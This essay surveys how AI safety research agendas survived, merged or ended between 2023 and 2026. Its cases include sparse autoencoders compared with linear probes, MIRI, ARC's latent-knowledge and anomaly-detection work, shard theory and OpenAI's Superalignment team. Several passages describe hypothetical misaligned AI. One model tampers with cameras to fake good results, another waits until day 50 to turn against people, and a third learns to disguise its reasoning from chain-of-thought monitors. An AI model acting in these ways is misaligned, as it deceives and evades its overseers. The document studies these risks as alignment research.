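| Natural abstractions | Test whether different minds learn similar concepts | Same name |
| Eliciting model anomalies | Collect strange failures as data for theory | Model psychopathology |
| Ambitious mechanistic interpretability | Reconstruct the algorithms inside a model | Reverse engineering |
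| EleutherAI interpretability | Build open tools for studying models | Sparse coding |
| Language-model interactions | Study how groups of models behave | Theory for aligning multiple AIs |
| Prosaic alignment | Adjust ordinary models by rewarding good output | Iterative alignment |
| Safety scaffolds | Surround a model with monitors and filters | Control |
| Mechanistic anomaly detection | Catch AI that fakes good measurements | Heuristic explanations |
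| Indirect deception monitoring | Detect lies from other signs | Lie and deception detectors |
| Externalised reasoning oversight | Check the reasoning a model writes down | Chain of thought monitoring |
| Social-instinct AGI | Learn from the brain circuits behind social instincts | Brainlike-AGI safety |
| Reward learning | Help models learn what people want | Assistance games |
| DeepMind scalable alignment | Help people supervise very capable agents | Debate |
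| Anthropic and NYU oversight work | Train for truthfulness when people cannot check answers | Debate |
| Open agency architecture | Plan with a world model that people can verify | Guaranteed-safe AI |
| Provably safe systems | Require proof that an action is safe | Guaranteed-safe AI |
| Hierarchical agency | Model agents made up of smaller agents | Aligning what? |
| Understanding optimisation | Define and measure optimisation | Agent foundations |
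| ARC Theory | Extract what a model knows but may hide | Heuristic explanations |
| FOCAL | Develop game theory for advanced AI | Theory for aligning multiple AIs |
| Leap | Sell interpretability tools | None |
| Imitation learning | Train models to copy human behaviour | None |
| Measuring out-of-distribution inputs | Build models that notice unfamiliar situations | None |
| Concept extrapolation | Extend learned concepts safely to new situations | None |
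| OpenAI Superalignment | Prepare to align an automated alignment researcher | None |
| Cyborgism | Pair human researchers with language models | None |
| Elicit | Supervise how a model reasons, not just its results | None |
| Cognitive emulation | Limit AI to humanlike reasoning | None |
| Question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI) | Write a goal for AI entirely in mathematics | None |
| Causal foundations | Use causal models to understand agents | None |
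| "Sharp left turn" project | Understand idealised goal-directed thinking | None |
| Shard theory | Explain values as many competing influences | None |
| Boundaries | Formalise the separation between agents and their surroundings | None |
| Disempowerment formalism | Define loss of power precisely | None |
| Performative prediction | Remove incentives for self-fulfilling predictions | None |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | Use cooperation theory to prevent AI-caused suffering | None |

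Of the 47 agendas, 12 (26%) were still listed under the same name after two years. Another 19 had been renamed or merged. If those count as surviving, the total is 31 (66%).

Some matches are debatable. The four weakest are EleutherAI's tools, mechanistic anomaly detection, indirect deception monitoring and externalised reasoning oversight. Their aims are similar to those of the 2025 headings they were matched to, but those headings are much broader or involve different people. Without these four, the loose figure would be 57%.

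However, three of the agendas marked "none" may have survived. Arb Research lists a Causal Incentives Working Group among Google DeepMind's safety teams, although causal foundations no longer has a heading. It describes Conjecture, the company behind cognitive emulation, as active but without public safety research that year. Arb Research found no named successor to Superalignment at OpenAI, but other groups are still trying to automate alignment research. Counting all three as survivors would raise the loose figure to 72%.

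An agenda can keep its aim while its methods change substantially. In 2023, externalised reasoning oversight included penalising a model during training for reasoning that looked dangerous. By 2025, Arb Research described such penalties as a threat to the agenda, because a model might learn to disguise its reasoning.

Survival also varied by type of work. By the loose rule, 10 of the 11 agendas for understanding existing models survived, but 9 of the 18 theoretical ones did. The numbers are small, and the groups are not quite comparable, because interpretability headings tend to describe broad methods that many teams use, while several of the theoretical ones describe one person's idea.

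Agendas with very few researchers survived almost as often as the others. The 2023 reviewers estimated that ten of the 47 agendas had the equivalent of two or fewer full-time researchers. By the loose rule, six of those ten survived, compared with 68% of the other 37. Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions and Steven Byrnes's work on social instincts all lasted with very few people. Superalignment, with an estimated 30 staff and about $100 million of computing power, did not last under that name. Perhaps a committed individual can carry on through changes that would break up a company team, but ten cases are too few to test this.

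### How the classification affects survival

In 2025, Arb Research stopped grouping agendas mainly by whether they aimed to understand models or control them, and instead grouped them by whether their methods look inside a model. It also made the headings "less charisma-based and more about solution type". This reduced the number of exact matches. In 2023, 17 of the 47 headings included the name of a team or organisation, and a heading such as "Redwood: mechanistic anomaly detection" was unlikely to survive the change.

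| 2023 headings | Same name in 2025 | Same name, renamed or merged |
|---|---|---|
| With a team or organisation in the name | 2 of 17 (12%) | 11 of 17 (65%) |
| Without one | 10 of 30 (33%) | 20 of 30 (67%) |

The two groups survived at almost the same rate under the loose rule, so the large difference in the strict column probably comes from the new headings rather than from team-based agendas ending more often.

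Reviewers may rename an agenda even when the researchers haven't changed their work. In the 2024 list, they replaced "prosaic alignment" with "iterative alignment" because they thought the people covered by a name should be able to endorse it. The same companies were still training their models in much the same way.

Mergers, by contrast, can make survival look too high. In 2023, the reviewers hoped that open agency architecture and provably safe systems would merge, and by 2024 they had listed the two under a single entry. Both therefore count as survivors, and would even if one of the two groups had stopped work. The 31 surviving agendas fall under only 26 headings in 2025.

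Some agendas look new only because an older one was split. Arb Research listed about 70 agendas in 2025, so more than half have no direct predecessor in the table. But 12 of its headings are types of evaluation, for subjects such as autonomy, deception and awareness of being tested, and the 2023 entry on capability evaluations already included several of these.

An agenda can also be left off a list while someone is still working on it. Byrnes commented under *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* that his agenda had been on the previous year's list but was missing from the new one. He was still working on it, and the reviewers put it back. Other researchers may not have noticed that their agendas were missing or thought it worth mentioning.

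### The graveyard

The appendices to the 2023 list include a "graveyard" of 17 older ideas. For ten of them, the reviewers name a successor or say the idea continues elsewhere. By this report's definitions, most of those ten would count as absorbed rather than exited, if their successors are still alive.

Five of the best-known entries are:

- Iterated amplification starts with a person who uses AI assistants to answer questions that would be too hard to answer alone. A new model learns to imitate the whole team, copies of it become the next assistants, and the cycle repeats.
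- Debate has two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge, in the hope that true claims are easier to defend than false ones.
- Impact measures penalise an AI for side effects, so that it does not cause damage on the way to its goal.
- Quantilizers choose at random from the best-scoring fraction, q, of the actions that a trusted person might take, instead of always taking the single best one. This makes any given action at most 1/q times as likely as it was for the person. If q is 10% and one in 10,000 of the person's actions would be disastrous, the risk rises to one in 1,000 at most.
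- Logical inductors assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them.

The table also lists HCH, a thought experiment about a person who can consult copies of themselves, and provably beneficial AI, which aimed for systems that could be proved to benefit people.

| Graveyard entry in 2023 | Successor named in 2023 | Position in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | Critiques and recursive reward modelling | No heading |
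| Debate | Critiques, among others | Has its own heading |
| Impact measures | Power aversion | No heading |
| Quantilizers | None | Mild optimisation has a heading |
| Logical inductors | None | No heading |
| HCH | QACI | No heading for either |
| Provably beneficial AI | Open agency architecture and Steve Omohundro's work | Continues in guaranteed-safe AI |

Work on debate was still going on in 2023 under different names. The same list described the oversight work at Anthropic and New York University as "debate 2.0", and included a Google DeepMind paper on a more efficient form of debate. In 2025, Arb Research listed six works under the heading "Debate", with contributors from Google DeepMind and the British government's AI Security Institute. It explained how debate would help in exactly the words that the 2023 list had used for DeepMind's scalable alignment. Someone who relied on the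 graveyard would have wrongly recorded that the work ended and was later revived.

Quantilizers are a less certain case. The method was in the graveyard, but it is one way of achieving mild optimisation, which was already a live agenda in 2023. Mild optimisation still has a heading in 2025, though the work and the group of people under it have changed. In 2023 it included research by Jeremy Gillen, and in 2024 a series of designs for AI that aims to meet a target instead of maximising a score. The four works in 2025 are a Google DeepMind paper on training agents to be short-sighted and three on keeping several needs in balance, as living things do. Gillen and Jobst Heitzig, who was among the people named in 2024, appear in 2025 under corrigibility, the study of AI that accepts correction.

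An idea may not survive even if it has a named successor. The reviewers directed readers from HCH to QACI, which received funding and was still listed in 2024 but has no heading in 2025. Impact measures led to power aversion, and in 2023 the reviewers already did not know whether anyone was working on that.

Whether an agenda appears to have survived can depend on which list is used. Amplification has no heading in Arb Research's 2025 edition, but *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), by a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, includes it as an example of scalable oversight, the effort to help people supervise AI whose work they cannot easily check. An idea can stay in such a classification because people still teach it or build on it, so its inclusion is weak evidence that anyone is developing amplification itself.

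The 2025 graveyard is much shorter. Arb Research lists half of Meta's research lab FAIR, including its work on a type of predictive model called JEPA, and the "science of evals", which studies how to make evaluations reliable. Neither is among the 16 unmatched agendas from 2023, so most agendas that left the list seem to have done so without a recorded ending. However, the graveyard on the review's own website is empty, so some entries may have been lost in copying.

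### "Total turnover" or nothing new?

People who know the field well have reached opposite conclusions about how much it changes. The 2023 list says in its introduction that the live agendas had "changed completely" in five years. A footnote exempts broad topics, or "vague stuff", such as ontology identification, the problem of how an AI's concepts relate to human ones. It then asks whether this "total turnover" will happen again by 2028, and predicts that a couple of agendas will still be around.

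A forum commenter discussing a different list saw an explosion of research groups but "basically no new agendas". Almost everything on that list seemed to the commenter to be at least five years old. For example, the commenter treated eliciting latent knowledge (the problem of getting a model's answers to match its internal knowledge) as a new version of Paul Christiano's earlier work on scalable oversight rather than a new agenda.

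They disagree less about what happened than about how to describe it. Both accept that research had changed form. The 2023 reviewers counted specific projects and methods, while the commenter counted the problems behind them. Applying different levels of detail to the 2023 list gives anything from near-total turnover to none:

| What has to survive from 2023 to 2025 | Survivors |
|---|---|
| A broad problem, such as corrigibility or interpretability | 13 of 13 |
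| An agenda, allowing for new names and mergers | 31 of 47 (66%) |
| An agenda with the same name | 12 of 47 (26%) |
| An agenda with the same name and at least one of the same listed researchers | 8 of 47 (17%) |

The first row uses the 13 subject groups that cover most of the agendas in the 2023 list. All 13 have a counterpart in 2025, and ontology identification has the same name in both years. The last row is probably too low, because the lists give only "some names" for each agenda. Red-teaming, for example, has no listed researcher in common between the two years, but it is unlikely that everyone left.

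Emergent misalignment shows why a better list would not settle the dispute. Researchers found that training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in many other ways. Arb Research calls this a new agenda and lists 17 works on it, but also files it under an old problem, that goals learned in training may generalise wrongly to new situations. Someone who classifies research by problem could still say that these new experiments belong to an old agenda.

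The middle of the table is the most useful for a comparison with machine learning. Broad problems such as corrigibility are more like image recognition, which nobody would expect to disappear in two years, than like capsule networks. Requiring an agenda to keep the same name is too strict. The loose rule comes closest to the definition of an exit used here, but it covers only two years, while the 2023 reviewers and the commenter were both talking about five.

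### What bibliometric studies can add

Bibliometric studies measure research through publications and citations. Their main advantage over the lists is that they can apply one rule to every year. For example, Silva's count of conference papers used the same definition of safety from 2020 to 2025, so reorganised headings cannot explain its trends. Such counts are useful for showing when a large topic began to grow rapidly and how its share changed.

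Conference counts are much less useful for following individual agendas, which are often too small. Arb Research lists four works on mild optimisation in 2025. If all four had been conference papers, they would have made up 0.3% of Silva's 1,282, and a drop from four to two could easily be chance. The counts also miss forum posts. Silva found about eight papers on agent foundations in 2025, and Arb Research lists ten works under that heading. The totals are similar, but several of the ten are forum posts, so the two sets probably overlap little.

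Searching by keyword creates a further problem, because different communities use different words. *Methodology* notes that some academics write "steerability" where others write "alignment". A search for "alignment" also returned unrelated papers on matching sequences. The definition of safety matters too, as the limited overlap between Silva's classification and Roytburg and Miller's showed.

Citations could help identify agendas that have been renamed. A study could start with the founding papers or posts of the 47 agendas and check each year whether new work with the same aim still cites them. If it included forum posts, it could connect social-instinct AGI with brainlike-AGI safety without relying on either name. It would also need to separate papers that develop an idea from those that mention it as background, since people may cite an abandoned agenda for years. It could not show why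 people stopped working on an agenda, because that information comes mostly from their own accounts.

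## Researchers' accounts of leaving alignment agendas

Five cases of researchers leaving an alignment agenda are publicly documented well enough to examine. Only some of these researchers gave up their original goals. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute shifted from research to public communication. The Alignment Research Center changed its approach to its central problem, the founders of shard theory moved into experiments, and OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team.

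### How a sparse autoencoder works

At each of its layers, a language model represents the text it is reading as long lists of numbers called activations. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, probably because the model has more concepts to keep track of than numbers to store them in, and so spreads each concept over many numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that tries to separate the concepts again. It rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few "features" from a dictionary of many thousands. In the simplest version it works like this:

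f = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × (sum of the entries of f)

Here x is the list of activations, each entry of f is the strength of one feature, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x from the features. Training adjusts W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ to make the loss small. The first part of the loss penalises poor reconstruction. The second part, weighted by λ, penalises the use of features, so only a few are active at once.

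Suppose the activations are two numbers, and the dictionary contains the features A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.2, 1.6) equals both 1.2A + 1.6B and 2C. Both rebuild it exactly, but using A and B takes a total strength of 2.8, while using C takes only 2, so training favours C. If C is the direction that the model uses for French text, the SAE has found it without anyone labelling French sentences.

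### The comparison with linear probes

By early 2025 many interpretability researchers had invested heavily in SAEs, including Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Researchers could not check directly whether an SAE had found a language model's true features, because nobody knows what those features are. Smith and colleagues therefore tested whether SAEs could do a practical task about as well as a simple alternative.

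The task was to detect harmful intent in requests to a chatbot. The alternative to SAEs was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations and labels the request harmful if the total is high enough. A probe learns its weights from labelled examples, so it should do well on similar requests. Smith and colleagues thought SAEs might do better on unfamiliar requests, because a detector restricted to a few meaningful features would have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns.

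The training set had 4,046 requests, some disguised with jailbreaks such as role-playing instructions. It also included innocent requests that looked harmful, such as asking how many words a dangerous question contained. The harder test had 3,850 requests from other collections, with jailbreaks and disguises absent from the training data.

The linear probe was nearly perfect even on the harder test. A detector that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, the SAE detector handled familiar kinds of request but did distinctly worse on new ones. Training the SAEs further on chatbot conversations closed only about half of the gap.

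Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. It did significantly worse than the ordinary probe on the harder test, so the SAE had probably discarded information that the probe needed. They also considered an explanation more favorable to SAEs, that the model has no single concept of harmful intent and the ordinary probe succeeded by combining many concepts that the SAE had correctly separated. The comparison was also slightly unfair to SAEs, because the team had used them to find formatting quirks that revealed which collection a request came from. Removing those quirks from the data may have helped the probe.

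In March 2025, the team announced that it was giving SAE research lower priority. It called the probe results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own", and also relied on other negative results from steering models, removing knowledge from them and further kinds of probing. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that SAEs occasionally beat ordinary methods on individual datasets, but that adding them to a set of those methods brought no consistent gain.

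Kantamneni and colleagues wrote in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that they had repeatedly been "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs", until they found a stronger baseline and the improvement disappeared. Weak baselines had also made architecture search look better than it was. They admitted that they had wanted SAEs to win, which makes their negative result more believable. The result isn't fully independent of the DeepMind study, though, since two of the five authors, Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, worked on both.

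### Why work on sparse autoencoders continued

Arb Research still listed 44 works on sparse coding, the wider name for this approach, in its 2025 inventory, compared with 33 under reverse engineering. It estimated that the equivalent of 50 to 100 people were working on sparse coding full time. Some of the works came out before DeepMind announced its decision and others were probably well under way, so the field did not necessarily ignore the decision.

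Several of the 44 are also critical of SAEs, including Kantamneni and colleagues' study and *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. A paper arguing that people should leave an agenda can therefore make the agenda look busier.

Some researchers who continued working on SAEs responded to the negative results. *SAEs Are Good for Steering—If You Select the Right Features*, by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, argued that earlier experiments had failed partly because they used the wrong features. Muhamed and colleagues reported that SAEs could improve the removal of unwanted knowledge, another task on which earlier attempts had disappointed.

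A more general reply is that a linear probe can find only what somebody has already thought to label, while an SAE may turn up a feature that nobody was looking for. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing*, also among the 44, used close relatives of SAEs to follow the steps by which a model reaches an answer, which a probe for one concept cannot do.

Smith and colleagues accepted part of this argument. They kept SAEs as a tool for investigating unexplained failures and were encouraged by Matryoshka SAEs, a new design that had reduced some known faults. Kantamneni and colleagues thought it reasonable to continue with a more ambitious version, as long as nobody mistook that hope for evidence for current SAEs.

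The DeepMind team planned to study how fine-tuning changes a model, how models behave after researchers deliberately make them deceptive, and how to interpret models that reason at length. Later in 2025 several of its members, joined by Engels, published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) describes the approach as using lightweight tools such as probes on concrete safety problems instead of trying to reverse-engineer a whole model. The approach makes failure easier to notice, though a critic could call it a retreat to easier problems.

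The evidence against current SAEs grew in 2026. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations that they had built from known features. Three of four leading designs found only 7–9% of the true features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. An SAE can reconstruct activations well with the wrong features because a dictionary with entries for "king" and "queen" can rebuild the right activations even if the underlying features are "royal", "male" and "female". Galichin had published on SAE features the year before, so this criticism again came from someone who had used the method. A real model's activations may differ from the artificial data, so the 7–9% figure may not apply to them.

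Linear probes have largely superseded SAEs for detecting concepts that people can already name. The evidence has also gone some way towards refuting the stronger hope that SAEs recover a model's true concepts. One influential team reduced its commitment to SAE research, but dozens of people carried on with it.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The DeepMind team published its data sources, methods and results, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published very little about the research it abandoned. In 2017 MIRI began a new programme alongside its public mathematical work, and Nate Soares, then its executive director, outlined the programme in 2018. The aim was to find an alternative to training networks by gradient descent, built on new foundations that would make an AI system understandable from the start. MIRI hired programmers for the work and kept the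 results private by default, partly because it was concerned that the results might speed up AI development in general.

In December 2020 MIRI announced that this research had largely failed, meaning that Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. Progress had been slower than they had hoped. MIRI depends on donations and had little to gain from reporting failure, so there is no good reason to doubt that its leaders had lost hope. But without the results, outsiders can't tell whether the approach was impossible or this team needed more time.

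MIRI turned to public communication later, for a different reason. In January 2024 it ranked policy and communications ahead of research. Malo Bourgon, its chief executive, said that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe. Public attention to AI risk in 2023 had also made persuading governments to stop the most dangerous development seem more feasible. MIRI's agent foundations researchers left during 2024, and several kept working on the subject independently. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

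*A Genealogy of AI Safety* gives a different explanation, attributing the decline of agent foundations partly to donors losing interest. The two explanations could both be right, since leaders naturally describe a change of strategy in terms of their own judgement, and a historian looking at grants will notice changes in funding.

The private programme was orphaned, although, unusually, its leaders stayed at MIRI and stopped the work themselves. They had published so little of it that hardly anyone else could take it up. Nobody published a test or proof that refuted it. Agent foundations also lost its main institutional base, but its research was public, so people elsewhere could continue it.

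### From latent knowledge to heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a small group of theorists in Berkeley that Paul Christiano founded in 2021. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out its first problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagined people using an AI to predict what cameras and other sensors would show, then choosing plans whose predicted results looked good. Some of those plans might produce those results by tampering with the cameras. The AI's predictions would depend on the tampering, so the AI would in some sense know about it, but the people would see nothing wrong.

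Asking the AI doesn't solve the problem, because it could learn either to report what it knows or to predict what a person watching the cameras would believe. Both produce the same answers whenever the person's beliefs are correct, so training on those cases can't determine which one the AI learns.

ARC worked on such problems by proposing an algorithm and then looking for any plausible story in which it eventually fails. This method rules out most ideas before anyone has to build them. ARC acknowledged that it can also rule out ideas that would have worked on real systems.

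By November 2022 ARC had a new plan, which its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates with a diamond in a vault. Normally the diamond appears on camera because light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps it for a perfect fake between two frames, the picture stays the same but the reason for it has changed. A monitor with a record of the normal reason could raise an alarm without any concept of theft.

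Mark Xu of ARC gave Filan (2023) an example closer to the danger the group had in mind. An AI checks every day whether day 50 has arrived, and plans to turn against people once it has. Its training covers only the first 40 days, so it has never misbehaved. But a full explanation of its good behaviour must include the fact that the check always gave the same answer, and on day 50 that is no longer true. Xu acknowledged that harmless facts change too, so an AI trained entirely before 2024 might set off the alarm on New Year's Day.

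The plan needs a precise definition of a "reason". ARC considered mathematical proof too strict for large networks and turned to heuristic arguments, in which two things count as unrelated until someone points out a connection. Twin primes, which are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, are an example. Near one million, about one number in 13.8 is prime. If n being prime were unrelated to n + 2 being prime, about one number in 13.8², or 190, would begin a twin pair. The pairs are about a third more common than that, partly because n + 2 is always odd when n is odd. Adding such connections corrects the estimate. ARC wanted a formal language in which a computer could correct estimates about a neural network in the same way.

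In an October 2024 overview, ARC still described eliciting latent knowledge as one of its two central problems, although it had dropped most of the approaches in the 2021 report. It had also begun to test heuristic methods on small language models. These methods estimated the chance of rare outputs better than simple random sampling, but no better than methods that searched for inputs likely to produce those outputs. Replying to a critic in the comments, one of ARC's researchers conceded that the group had spent too much effort on one narrow version of the theory.

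### A former researcher's objections

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left doubting that its plan could succeed. His greatest worry, as he explained in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025), was that some of a network's behavior has no explanation inside the network. For example, the language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because those words appeared together in its training text, and its weights contain no deeper reason. But if "this model behaves nicely when we ask it to" can also be accepted without further explanation, ARC's method will miss the deception it is supposed to catch.

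ARC had hoped to manage this with a scoring rule that directed limited compute to the behaviour that mattered. Matolcsi doubted that anyone could write one. A model might learn that apples fall and the Moon orbits the Earth without learning any theory of gravity. If the rule rewarded deeper explanations, the search might use up its compute rediscovering Newton's laws before it found any sign of deception.

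He had a related objection to explanations that refer to goals. One can reasonably explain full supermarket shelves by saying that competent staff want to fill them. But saying that the diamond appears on camera because a competent AI wants it to would be useless, since that is true whether the AI guards the diamond or fakes the picture.

Matolcsi acknowledged that he had never fully understood Christiano's and Xu's thinking, that his memories were fading, and that he expected to have misrepresented some of their thinking. But ARC supported him while he was writing and recommended the account to its readers, which suggests that the group considered it broadly fair. In the comments, an ARC researcher came to agree that no realistic application could avoid the problem of brute facts. *Heuristic explanations*, in the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, lists the critique among the agenda's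 outputs.

ARC's agenda has changed since Matolcsi left. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a more concrete aim, which is to estimate a network's average behaviour from its structure at least as accurately as random testing could with the same computing time. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three unrelated conditions hold, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The combined chance is one in 10¹⁸, so random testing would need roughly 10¹⁸ trials. Someone who understood the structure could estimate each condition's chance separately, with about three million trials in total.

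In 2026 a researcher who had returned to ARC replied to Matolcsi that the group now intends to explain everything a network computes, so it no longer needs a rule for choosing what to explain. The method would take as given only facts about the outside world, such as the link between "Barack" and "Obama", which it learns from data. The researcher called the new answers bolder and more falsifiable, though not necessarily more comforting.

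Anomaly detection, which originally connected explanations with latent knowledge, has become optional. An ARC staff member wrote in a 2026 overview that it was "mostly on the back burner" and that nobody had turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. So the original problem became part of a broader attempt to explain neural networks, and the connection between the two is now one of the least developed parts of the plan.

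Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC* he put the chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes the researchers' own work obsolete at about 10%. Matolcsi had reported that his colleagues usually said 10–20%, and his own estimate was much lower. People who agreed on 10% could still disagree about whether to stay. Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%, and he thinks that makes the work worth attempting even though it will probably fail.

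### Shard theory

Shard theory began as an account of how people acquire values. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed it in 2022, mainly in online essays. When an action brings a reward, they argued, the brain strengthens whatever thoughts led to the action. A baby who has tasted juice becomes more likely to reach for juice when it is in view. Many of these learned influences, or shards, compete in every decision, and a person's values consist of these shards rather than a single desire for reward. Turner and Pope expected reinforcement learning to shape an AI in a similar way.

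In early 2023 Turner and several collaborators looked for such influences in a small network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in a maze. The cheese had always been near the top right corner during training, so the network tended to head for the corner as well as the cheese. Turner's group recorded the network's activations in a maze with cheese and in the same maze without it. When they subtracted the difference from the network's activations as it ran, the network mostly ignored the cheese.

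They then applied the idea to a language model:

new activations = old activations + c × (activations for "Love" − activations for "Hate")

The number c sets the strength of the change, and a suitable value made the model's text more affectionate. This helped to start activation engineering, which was still on Arb Research's list in 2025. By then shard theory had no heading, and the list mentioned it as a cross-reference under work on the character of chatbots. Turner had moved to Google DeepMind, and his listed works included one on steering its Gemini models. Steering at first beat plain written instructions at making Gemini more truthful, but the advantage disappeared with a newer version of Gemini that followed instructions better. The SAE comparison had ended in much the same way.

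Of the five departures, this one is the least explained. Turner kept the name "shard theory" for a group of junior researchers he mentored, but described the group's purpose as inventing methods, including steering and a way to confine what a network learns to chosen parts of it. Neither he nor Pope reported that the theory had failed a decisive test. In the maze experiment, the network behaved as if it had two goals, which is compatible with the theory but could be expected without accepting a theory of human values. The experimental work became part of activation engineering, and the theory seems to have faded because the methods it inspired were easier to develop without it.

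### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team aimed to solve the main technical problems of controlling superhuman AI within four years, largely by building an AI that could do alignment research. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that July.

The team's best-known experiment was a stand-in for a future in which people supervise AI more capable than themselves. A model about as capable as GPT-2 labelled training examples, with some mistakes, and the researchers trained the much stronger GPT-4 on those labels. They measured success as

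gap recovered = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (best possible score − supervisor's score)

where the best possible score is what GPT-4 reaches after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 84% and the best possible score is 90%, the student has recovered 24 of 30 points, or 80%. The team got close to that on language tasks with its best method. It recovered far less when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer.

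Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, ten months after the announcement. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities for some time, that safety had come second to new products, and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. *Fortune* reported that the team had never received the promised 20%. In a warm farewell that gave no sign of a dispute, Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AI.

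The research continued. Leike joined Anthropic that month to work on much the same problems, and in 2025 Arb Research listed him as head of Anthropic's Scalable Alignment team. Arb also listed a Google DeepMind group working on automated alignment research, but found no public alignment agenda at OpenAI. It listed 12 works on using existing models to align other models. Two had "weak-to-strong generalization", the name of the OpenAI team's experiment, in their titles, and a third had "superalignment".

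OpenAI orphaned the programme, and other organisations absorbed much of the research. No experiment had shown that the approach could not work.

### Who writes an account, and when

These accounts are most useful for the facts that paper counts leave out. For example, readers would naturally assume that the failed probe comparison had settled the matter for Smith and colleagues if they had not said otherwise. Admissions against the writer's own interest, such as MIRI's report of failure, deserve particular weight.

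But most of these people explained themselves after they had decided, and hindsight can easily make a decision look more orderly than it was. A published list of reasons does not show how much each one counted at the time. Some people also have reasons to stay silent. *Vox* reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had required departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then said it would drop the requirement, but statements made before then are hard to interpret.

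Predictions are harder to adjust afterwards. ARC once wrote that it expected to keep working on similar theoretical problems until it became more pessimistic about solving them or grew large enough to branch out. Christiano goes further in *Returning to ARC*, saying that if the current approach fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6–12 months. By the end of 2027, anyone will be able to compare that forecast with what ARC says it has learned.

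The larger problem is that people who drift away usually write nothing, as the small number of abandoned agendas in the inventories suggests. If people are more likely to write about some kinds of ending than others, readers of the published accounts will misjudge how common each kind is. Suppose 20 agendas end, five because a test failed and 15 because the researchers took other jobs. If four of the first group and three of the second publish an explanation, failed tests will account for 57% of the explanations but only 25% of the endings. Asking everyone on an old inventory what happened, including those who never announced that they had left, would give a fairer sample.

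## Surveys, interviews and theories of why research topics change

Surveys and interviews can reach people who stayed with an agenda and people who left without publicly explaining why. But many of those invited don't answer, and those who do may not know why they or their colleagues picked a topic. Several theories therefore involve causes that researchers might not mention, such as the chips they use or the organisations that pay them.

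### What language researchers believe about their field

The fullest survey in machine learning covers natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports answers from 327 people, about 5% of those who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main conferences in the previous three years. Respondents said whether they agreed with each statement, then guessed how many of their colleagues would agree.

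| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| The field focuses too much on benchmark scores | 88% | 65% |
| NLP should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% |
| The field focuses too much on scaling up models | 72% | 58% |
| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |
| Most recent work on explainable models is on the wrong track | 50% | 36% |
| Scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |

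Respondents greatly overestimated how happy their colleagues were with the field's direction. Michael and colleagues point out that an early-career researcher may avoid an important topic because they mistakenly think the community doesn't value it. Misjudging colleagues' views could also keep a topic going after most people working on it have lost faith in it, because each assumes the others still believe in it.

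The survey was a poor guide to what researchers did next. In mid-2022, 72% of respondents complained about the focus on scale, yet the field's largest change was toward language models, whose share of papers at the leading conferences had more than quadrupled by 2025. Both can be true, because some of those papers may have studied the models' faults, and newcomers probably wrote many of them.

The sample was also unbalanced. Americans made up 58% of respondents but 35% of members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and 37% of respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter. About three-quarters were academics, which affects the results on some questions. For example, 82% of academics thought private firms had too much influence on the field, compared with 58% of people in industry.

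The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence later surveyed AI researchers in general for a report on the future of the field, AAAI (2025), and received 475 responses. In the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, 74% of those who answered agreed that hype drives the direction of AI research. However, only 36% of respondents, about 170 people, chose to answer that set of questions. The question also assumed that there was a gap between perception and reality and that it did harm, because it asked how the gap was hindering research.

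### Cycles of easy and difficult work

Interviews give more detail about how a topic runs its course. Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023), in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, spoke to 26 NLP researchers for about an hour each. Many described a cycle that repeats every few years:

1. A key paper introduces a method that works well.
2. Other researchers apply the method to one task after another. Gururaja and colleagues call this the "exploit" phase.
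3. The obvious applications run out, and further successes become unsurprising and hard to publish.
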